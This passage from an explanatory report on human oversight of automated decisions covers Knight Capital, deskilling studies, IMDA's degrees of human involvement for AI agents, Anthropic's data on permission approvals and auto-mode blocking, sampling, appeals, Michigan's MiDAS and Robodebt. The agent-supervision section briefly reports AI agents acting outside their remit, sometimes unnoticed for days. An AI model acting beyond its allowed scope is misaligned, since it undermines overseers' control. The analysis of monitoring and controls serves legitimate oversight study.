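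Knight had no procedure for halting the router and had not told its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system. They searched for the cause while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and the old code then began sending orders from those servers as well. After the orders stopped, Knight could still lose money on about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning.

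In the formula's terms, the router made roughly 89,000 trades a minute, nearly all of them wrong, at an average loss of about $115, which cost Knight over $10 million a minute. Nobody could have reviewed the trades one by one, but a program could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC found that Knight had no such control. The firm already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. It had also been warned in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

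In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. Knight's case unfolded extremely fast. A benefit agency that stops 400 payments a day has hours to react, though it may also take much longer to notice a problem.

### Why watching is hard

At Knight, people could see something dramatic happening, but a supervisor usually watches a system that works. Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance by Mackworth (1950), writes that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm with a sound must do it. Half an hour is a rough figure from research on watching displays and will vary with the task, but an organisation should not count on a manager's attention through an eight-hour night shift.

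Somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Many flashing lights at once confuse people more than they help. Requiring the supervisor to write down the readings doesn't ensure attention either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. The shop could instead trigger the refund alarm at irregular times, without touching real payments, and measure how long the manager takes to respond. It should tell her afterwards that it was a drill. Bainbridge warns against making the system itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

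A supervisor may also be unable to judge what she sees. Organisations often install software because it can take more factors into account than a person can, and do so faster. Bainbridge points out that nobody can then check in real time whether the software is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and if the organisation automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why hers should override the software's. This argument is strongest for complex decisions. A duty manager can see that refunds have tripled without understanding the fraud model, provided she knows the normal range. The screen should therefore show that range next to the current figure, which Knight's screen did not do.

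Software can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the refund program can't read one courier's delivery records and passes those claims to a clerk, the totals stay normal until the clerk's queue overflows. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously, and to report unusual activity as well as bad results.

Understanding a situation also takes time. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A manager called away from other work by an alarm has no such preparation. Where stopping the system does little harm, the simplest answer is to let her stop it first and look for the cause afterwards. If she had to confirm the fault before halting refunds, it would cost the shop £1,200 for every minute she spent doing so.

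### Losing the skill to take over

Stopping the system may not be enough. If the benefit software fails for a month, caseworkers have to decide the cases themselves, and they may no longer know how. Bainbridge argued that manual and mental skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. The person who takes over also needs more skill than average, because a failure usually calls for non-routine action.

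*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skills fade in this way among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. It studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths, and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the decline was larger at centres with higher starting rates.

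According to the review, nobody assigned examinations to the two periods at random, so a change in the season or in the kind of patient could explain the drop. The larger decline at the better centres may also be partly a statistical effect, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

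| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were neither better nor worse after using AI than before, but some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish estimate was a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian trial is evidence against a loss of that size but not against a smaller one, though the two studies measured different growths in different patients.

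Skill loss among these doctors is therefore possible but unproven. They kept doing the examination themselves, whereas a supervisor who settles no refunds and reads no benefit files gets far less practice. Her risk of losing skill may be higher than the studies suggest, though neither measured it. IMDA adds that AI agents often take over the entry-level tasks from which new staff used to learn, which can leave an organisation unable to do critical work when the agents are unavailable.

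As a remedy, Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual work in each shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. The benefit agency could have every caseworker decide a few files a week without the software. She argues that written procedures are not enough, because they can't cover every fault and the organisation keeps a person there to handle the faults they don't cover. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

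### Supervising AI agents

A refund program makes one kind of decision over and over, while an AI agent takes many different steps. An agent told to resolve a customer's complaint might read her messages, change her address, pay her £20 and write to the courier. A mistake at the first step can affect all the later ones. In incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, agents acted outside their remit, and sometimes nobody noticed for days or longer.

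The current version of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, describes four degrees of human involvement.

| Degree | When a person must approve | Closest level of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | Case-by-case approval |
| Agent and human collaborate | Before significant steps, such as a payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | Referral with supervision |
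| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Referral |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though people may audit the actions later | Supervision or after-the-fact review |

IMDA advises organisations to reserve approval for steps that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, such as opening a database outside its normal work. The loss formula helps explain why. It assumes that damage builds up minute by minute, so a quick stop prevents most of it. But an agent that deletes the customer database does all the damage in one step, before a supervisor can react. The organisation therefore has to require approval beforehand or deny the agent the power to delete.

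Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's examples, follows this pattern. It reads files without asking, but by default it needs the user's approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. The agent has to ask again if a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user has already allowed.

For steps that don't need approval, IMDA recommends automatic alerts, for instance when an agent tries to enter a system without permission or repeats the same operation too often. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should pause the agent until a person has reviewed them. If no supervisor can be reached, the system should refuse the action. IMDA also prefers access controls to written instructions, because an agent told not to use the payment system may still use it if it has access.

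If a person stops an agent partway through a task, the agent may have made a £20 payment but not recorded it. A second agent, or the same one after a restart, may then pay again. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent record each step as it goes and by putting irreversible steps last.

### What people do with permission requests

Most of the 2026 data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops. The median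 turn is about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users move from approving each action to actively monitoring. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. However, users who no longer approve actions beforehand have more to correct afterwards, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean closer attention. The figures also do not measure how many serious mistakes users missed.

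Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most requests probably concerned harmless commands, so the company also measured how often people refused a dangerous one. A research firm planted one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests to each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

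An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through. Asking a person about every command as well would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. These figures cover only dangerous commands, so they do not measure how often the check blocks harmless ones.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default in its product. The testers were also working on an artificial project, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation tires people out, but points out that the check misses 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. An agent that works all night may have several chances to produce a dangerous command.

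People seem to respond differently when an agent asks for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests for single actions. The gap suggests that users read the plans, but it does not measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan as a matter of taste. In the earlier study, Anthropic's model classified only 0.8 per cent of a million agent actions as irreversible. If that is roughly right, an agent that took 1,000 steps and asked only before the irreversible ones would make about eight requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

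## The system decides and people check afterwards

Under after-the-fact review, the most limited level of human responsibility, nobody watches decisions as they happen. People write the rules before the software runs, check a sample of its decisions later, and hear appeals. These checks can find a constant error, which live monitoring misses because the totals always look normal. But a wrong decision has already taken effect by the time someone finds it, so this level suits decisions whose damage the organisation can undo.

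### Rules set in advance

No person sees a case before the outcome, so a mistake in the rule reaches everyone the rule covers. Before using the rule, the organisation should run it on closed cases and look at every result that differs from the original decision. At the shop, this test would show if someone had typed 13 days instead of 30 into the refund rule. The test can't expose a mistake that staff were already making by hand, because the old and new decisions would agree. To find that kind of mistake, somebody has to compare the rule with the law or contract it is meant to carry out.

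People still have to choose which cases a learned model may settle, what score a case needs, and which cases the software must leave alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry into an Australian system for reclaiming welfare payments, recommended that the welfare agency document such exclusions and normally write them into the technical specification. It also recommended that departments tell people in plain language when software decides, and make the rules available to independent experts. An agency may have good reason to keep some details from the general public, such as the exact amount that triggers a fraud check, because full publication would also help cheats.

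The organisation should also record which version of the rule produced each decision. Otherwise, staff who later discover a faulty version can't tell whose cases it affected.

### Checking a sample

Suppose a share *r* of all decisions is wrong and staff check *n* of them, drawn at random. Each decision is right with probability 1 − *r*, so all *n* are right with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

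1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Error rate, *r* | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of decisions staff need to check is roughly three divided by the error rate they want to rule out. It hardly depends on the total, so a shop with a million refunds needs about the same sample as one with 10,000. If staff check 299 refunds and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, though a million refunds could still include several thousand wrong decisions.

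The formula works only if checkers recognise every error. If they catch only half, they need to check 598 cases instead of 299. Checkers who reread only the data the software used may miss almost all errors of some kinds, such as a missing doctor's letter, so they should contact the claimants for part of the sample.

Sampling also takes time. If the benefit agency's software stops 400 payments a day and staff check ten of them, checking 299 will take 30 working days. If 1 per cent of those stops are wrong, the software will have wrongly stopped about 120 payments by then.

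A sample large enough to detect errors across all cases may be far too small to detect errors affecting a minority of claimants. If claimants with foreign medical records make up 2 per cent of the total, a random sample of 299 contains only about six of their cases. Even if the software is wrong in one in ten of that group's cases, the sample has only about a 45 per cent chance of including any of those errors.

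Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the decisions into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. To get 299 cases from the small group in a single random sample, the agency would have to check about 14,950 files, which would cost roughly £450,000 at £30 each. Two separate samples of 299 would cost about £18,000.

The agency must then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose staff find three errors among the 299 majority cases and 30 among the 299 others. Combining the samples without weighting gives an error rate of 5.5 per cent, which is too high because the small group, where errors are more common, is heavily over-represented. The correct estimate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 1.2 per cent. The agency can also sample other groups more heavily, such as stopped payments or decisions from the week after a software update.

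### Correcting every similar case

Three errors in a sample of 299 suggest about 1,000 in 100,000 decisions, though the true number could plausibly be from 200 to 2,900. If the agency repays only the three claimants in the sample, it knowingly leaves nearly all the damage in place.

Staff therefore have to find the cause of each error. A clerk's isolated slip may need only one correction. If the cause is a rule or a faulty data source, the agency should stop using it, search its records for every decision that the rule or data source affected, and stop collecting any money claimed under those decisions. It should then reverse the wrong decisions, including those in closed cases, without waiting for people to apply or complain. The agency has the same duty when an appeal reveals the error.

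This is expensive, so an agency has a motive to treat each error as isolated. An accountable owner outside the team that runs the software is better placed to decide whether an error is isolated.

### Appeals and what their results measure

Appeals let the person affected add facts that the software never had and that no sample of existing files contains. But they start only if that person objects. Some of the largest published counts of appeals come from American health insurance, although these include appeals against denials made by people as well as by software.

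*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, a federal website. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. Insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 figures from the largest insurers, and its appeal results cover only non-urgent requests.

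| Insurance and type of denial | Year | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims after treatment | 2024 | 0.3% | 34–37% |
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment | 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, approval before treatment | 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
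| HealthCare.gov plans, approval before treatment | 2025 | Not reported | 43% |

The first row gives a range because KFF says insurers upheld 66 per cent of appealed denials, but its printed counts work out to 63 per cent. The two Medicare Advantage rows cover different sets of insurers and requests, so they are weak evidence that reversals became rarer.

Many people do not know that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40 per cent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 per cent were unsure. An appeal also takes time and evidence, so it may not be worth making over a small bill. Some denials, such as those for duplicate claims, give nobody a reason to appeal. Duplicate claims fall under administrative reasons, which made up a quarter of the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers gave for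 denials.

As with the "90 per cent error rate" in the nH Predict lawsuit, the share of appeals that succeed is not the error rate among all decisions. A formula shows how far apart the two can be. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal, *o* the share of appeals that succeed and *u* the error rate among the denials nobody appeals, then

error rate among all denials = *a*·*o* + (1 − *a*)·*u*,

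provided that every appeal ends correctly. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, *a*·*o* is 11.5 per cent of 80.7 per cent, or about 9 per cent. The overall error rate is then 9 per cent if every unappealed denial was right and 98 per cent if every one was wrong. Appeals alone can't narrow this range, but a random sample of unappealed denials can, because it estimates *u*.

Even the 9 per cent is uncertain. According to KFF, a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked documents. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent body, and KFF reports that federal inspectors have suggested this gives insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal. A high reversal rate may therefore reflect close review of appeals as much as careless denials. Reversal rates also differ widely between companies. In 2025, Centene reversed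 more than 90 per cent of appealed Medicare Advantage denials, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 per cent.

The notice of a decision has to reach people and explain the result well enough for them to contest it, whether the organisation offers appeals by choice or because the law requires them. People also need protection while they wait for the outcome of an appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the welfare agency stop recovering a debt while somebody disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue.

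### False fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. According to Michigan Public (2015), a local broadcaster, the program looked for differences between claimants' and employers' information. In 2014 the agency recorded over 26,000 cases of fraud, more than five times the yearly average. Government Technology reports that the program also decided cases going back to 2007.

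Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes what followed a mismatch. The system sent the person a questionnaire through an electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which they may have had no reason to check, and allowed 10 days for a reply. They then learned by letter that they faced a fraud charge. If they did not appeal within 30 days, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

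The 93 per cent error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS comes from an early, partial review. The Associated Press (2017) reports that the state had examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, and that the rate applied to those the computer had decided alone. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives a lower rate from the completed review and allows a comparison with cases in which a person took part.

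| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, which then referred the case to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong, but 44 per cent of them still were, which is a terrible error rate for fraud charges. Cases were not referred to investigators at random, so stronger evidence in the referred cases may explain some of the difference.

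A reversal meant that the agency withdrew the charge of fraud, but many of these people had still been overpaid. The agency says that in most reversed cases the claimants were not entitled to the money but had not intended to cheat.

Nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 cases in the table. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 others, about 7 per cent of the total, while the review reversed roughly 44,000 unchallenged findings. Many people probably never had a fair chance to object. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency failed to give the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. The auditor also found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals. The small number of appeals was therefore no sign that the system was accurate, and the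 outcomes of those appeals were a clear warning of errors.

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, and in 2017 it made this change part of a federal court settlement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It eventually corrected similar cases together, whether or not the claimant had complained. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) says the state had repaid more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people but was still looking for about 500 others. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that victims waited nearly nine years for a further $20 million settlement for the financial damage.

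### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that welfare recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. If the two differed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required details from the employer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The department replaced this work with the scheme that became known as Robodebt, according to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

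The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and moved fully online in September 2016. The government planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The department wrote to each recipient, telling her to explain the discrepancy on a website. If she did not answer, or confirmed the employer's figure, the program spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the average for a fortnight was above the permitted income, the program treated the benefit as an overpayment and raised a debt. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty.

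The Social Security Act, however, bases the benefit on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. A student might have earned A$13,000 between July and December, then claimed support for the rest of the financial year, when she earned nothing. The program would have counted A$500 of income in every fortnight of the year, including those for which she had truthfully declared none.

She then had to disprove the debt. The department asked for details from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed. The designers had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most would end up with averaged debts.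 By late January 2017, 99,404 people had such debts, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that in this phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

Some recipients appealed and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because an average cannot by itself prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department gathered other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It should have referred the rulings to the Department of Social Services, which could have appealed against them, but until 2018 that department took little interest in the rulings. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about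 them.

The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019, shortly before it settled a case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it announced that it would correct every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The department could have begun these corrections years earlier if it had treated the early tribunal rulings as findings about the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended a system to alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues. It also recommended that first-level decisions with wider implications be published.

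### The missing reviewer and the wrong rule

Anton van den Hengel, an Australian AI researcher, argued in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that the Robodebt scheme involved no AI and that its problems came from human decisions, which automation merely applied on a large scale. He disagreed with the conclusion, which both cases might suggest, that a person should have approved every decision.

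He is right about the averaging. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt. Staff handled the cases, but if a recipient did not respond, they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt. A reviewer who followed that rule correctly would have approved the student's false debt.

The scale still mattered a good deal, because at 20,000 files a year officers would have needed 43 years to get through 866,857 cases, and the worst results would probably have been discovered long before they finished. Officers under the old system also did much more than approve a calculation. They sometimes used averages too, but often with the recipient's agreement that the figure matched her real income. An officer who has to speak to the recipient before raising a debt will notice that a letter went to an old address. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes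 the Commission as saying that the automated rules had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

Michigan's records allow a rough split between the two causes. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals, all in cases with some staff involvement.

| Reason for reversing the fraud finding | Share of reversals |
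|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information when the agency reached her | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Michigan's averaging had the same flaw as Australia's. Someone who worked for two months and claimed benefits in the third appeared to have earned wages while claiming. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Nearly three-quarters of these reversals therefore came from a rule that stayed in place after staff became involved, and adding staff without changing the rule would have made little difference. Earlier contact with the claimant might have prevented the 15 per cent, and careful reading of the file should have prevented most of the 5 per cent. The agency reversed averaging cases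 unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many failed to do, so some of these claimants may have worked while claiming.

In the cases that the computer decided alone, the lack of a human investigator probably mattered more. These cases account for over three-quarters of all reversals in the completed review, and the most common reason for reversal was a lack of intent to cheat. A mismatch between two records can't show whether somebody lied or misunderstood a form. An investigator could at least have asked, but the system could make a finding of fraud without hearing from the accused.

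The two causes need different remedies. Staff in contact with claimants need the time and authority to drop a case. To avoid applying an unlawful rule, someone has to compare it with the law before the first decision. In Australia, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services did this in 2014 and warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year did not mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary.

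## Who answers for the decision at each level

When the benefit agency wrongly stops a claimant's payments, several parties may be responsible, each in a different sense. A developer wrote the faulty rule, a caseworker was assigned to check its results, a director had halved the time for checks, and the agency owes the claimant her money.

### Five kinds of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of responsibility: causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. It then divides moral responsibility in two, because an outcome may be a person's own doing, so that others can reasonably ask for her reasons, even if she does not deserve blame.

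| Kind | Question about a wrongful benefit stop | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Who or what helped to bring it about? | The contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together produced the result |
| Duty | Whose job was it to prevent it? | The task belongs to the person's role, and she is able to perform it |
| Account | Who has to explain it? | The person acted by choice and could have foreseen the result, or her office requires her to explain |
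| Blame | Who deserves criticism? | The person acted by choice, could have foreseen the result and fell short of a standard of care |
| Liability | Who must pay or face punishment? | For negligence: a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and the duty was meant to prevent |

A caseworker who approves a wrongful stop helps to cause it, but she does not deserve blame if her screen left out the doctor's letter and she had no other way to find it. Liability can also exist without blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and a manufacturer for a defective product, even if its managers were careful.

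Software can cause an outcome and perform a task, but Porter and colleagues do not assign it duty, blame or liability. Software cannot choose to act otherwise, and no legal system treats it as a person. An organisation can have all five of these kinds of responsibility.

### The reviewer's share and the owner's share

The table below applies these conditions to the five levels. It describes a sensible division of duties, but a law or contract may divide them differently.

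| Level | The reviewer answers for | The accountable owner answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Advised decision | Her decision in every case | The quality of the advice, and the time and training reviewers get |
| Case-by-case approval | Each approval, as far as she could have spotted the error | All of that, and whether approval catches errors at all |
| Referral | Her decisions in referred cases | The threshold, and the errors in clear cases |
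| Supervision | Noticing an alarm and stopping the system | Alarms, limits, the power to stop, and errors too constant to notice |
| After-the-fact review | Careful sampling and fair appeals | The rule, its results, and the correction of every similar case |

The software's builder, whether a vendor or the agency's own developers, must test the system, describe its known weaknesses and report changes. These duties are much the same at every level, but they matter more at the limited levels, where fewer people can stop a fault before it reaches the claimant. The agency is usually liable at every level, and it owes the claimant an explanation because she deals with the agency, not its supplier.

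In the earlier referral example, 120 of the 10,000 proposed benefit stops were wrongful and still stood. Caseworkers had read the files in 80 of these cases and must answer for them, though they may have had no fair chance of spotting some of the errors. The other 40 were among the 8,000 clear files that nobody read, so no caseworker answers for them. Whoever approved the threshold answers for the number of wrongful stops it let through, because she could have calculated beforehand that there would be about 40, even though she could not have known which claimants would be affected.

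When people have limited responsibility for individual cases, the duties to prevent and explain errors move to those who designed, approved and funded the process. Liability mostly stays with the organisation. Blame moves only if somebody further up could have foreseen the errors and acted differently. If the agency tested its software well and chose a defensible threshold, a wrongly stopped payment may be nobody's fault, but somebody must still explain it, repay the claimant and find out whether the same thing happened to others.

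One person's responsibility does not always shrink when another's grows. If a director allows one minute per file, the director is responsible for that limit, but a caseworker who spends the minute looking at her phone is still responsible for not reading the file.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued in 2004 that responsibility for some machine actions disappears altogether. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, has five steps:

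1. It is just to hold a person responsible only if she had control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it, and the manufacturer answers if it behaves differently.
3. Some machines go on learning while they work. Their behaviour then depends on what they encounter, and neither manufacturer nor operator can predict it.
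4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
5. People will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

In one of his examples, a group of lifts learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, and that a machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors.

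The third step does not apply to many automated decisions. A fixed refund rule does not learn, and an agency can train a model once and leave it unchanged until it has tested the next version. Robodebt used a fixed rule, and anyone who understood it could have predicted its effect on a student with irregular earnings.

A more general objection to the fourth step is that it demands control over the particular error. The lift manufacturer cannot predict which passenger will be stranded, but it can measure how often passengers wait half an hour, and it can add a rule that sends a lift to any floor where someone has waited five minutes. Matthias anticipates part of this objection in a footnote, where he says that performance statistics do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, so they do not settle who is responsible. They may not settle who controlled a particular wait, but they do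 bear on who chose to run a system with a known rate of long waits. In another footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) develop this objection in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on public roads if she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

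Other critics accept that there is a gap but deny that it matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that a bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and on their view it can accept the same from AI if the risk is as low as technology allows and falls fairly on those exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves engineers to decide what is reasonable. They compare medicine, where courts have moved away from relying on professional opinion alone to decide whether a doctor was negligent. A book chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argues both that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

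These objections do not refute the narrower claim that sometimes nobody deserves blame for a particular automated error. Even then, someone may still have a duty or be liable. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That is largely an enforcement problem, since a company that ignores a rule still has a duty to follow it.

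### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps and attribute them as much to how organisations work as to software that learns.

A culpability gap arises when harm occurs and everyone involved has a good excuse. Suppose an employer's record contains a small mistake, a contractor's model gives that record too much weight, and the agency's rule leaves no time for a reply. Each fault might have been harmless alone. Large organisations have long had this difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, and opaque software adds to it. People who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

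The moral accountability gap concerns the explanations people ordinarily give each other. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to explain her conclusion to a patient, and may then find it harder to examine her own reasoning.

Officials also have to explain themselves to a body, such as a parliament or a court, that can question them and impose consequences. A public accountability gap arises when they cannot. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research by Zouridis and colleagues on how digital systems contribute to this gap. These systems have moved much of the discretion in public agencies from caseworkers who met citizens to the IT staff who turn legislation into code and the analysts who handle the data. Both groups usually work out of public view. Some private contractors behind American welfare systems could not or would not explain their systems' failures.

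The active responsibility gap is the risk that those who build or use a system will not see preventing harm as part of their job, or will lack the skill or motivation to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public, and that their effects on privacy are not her concern.

A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A model that explains its outputs may help the caseworker talk to the claimant, but the explanation does not show who should have checked the rule against the law. A compensation fund pays the claimant without giving anyone a reason to prevent the next error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "solutionism" for the belief that one such technical or legal tool is enough.

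### Meaningful human control

Their own remedy is meaningful human control, which builds on work by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) and sets two conditions for the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures.

The first condition, called tracking, requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. A claimant's stay in hospital is a reason to excuse her late form. The software need not recognise this if a caseworker does and can change the result in time. A system can meet the condition without human supervision if its surroundings are simple enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with signs it can read. By the same reasoning, the toaster refund can be under meaningful human control even though no clerk sees it.

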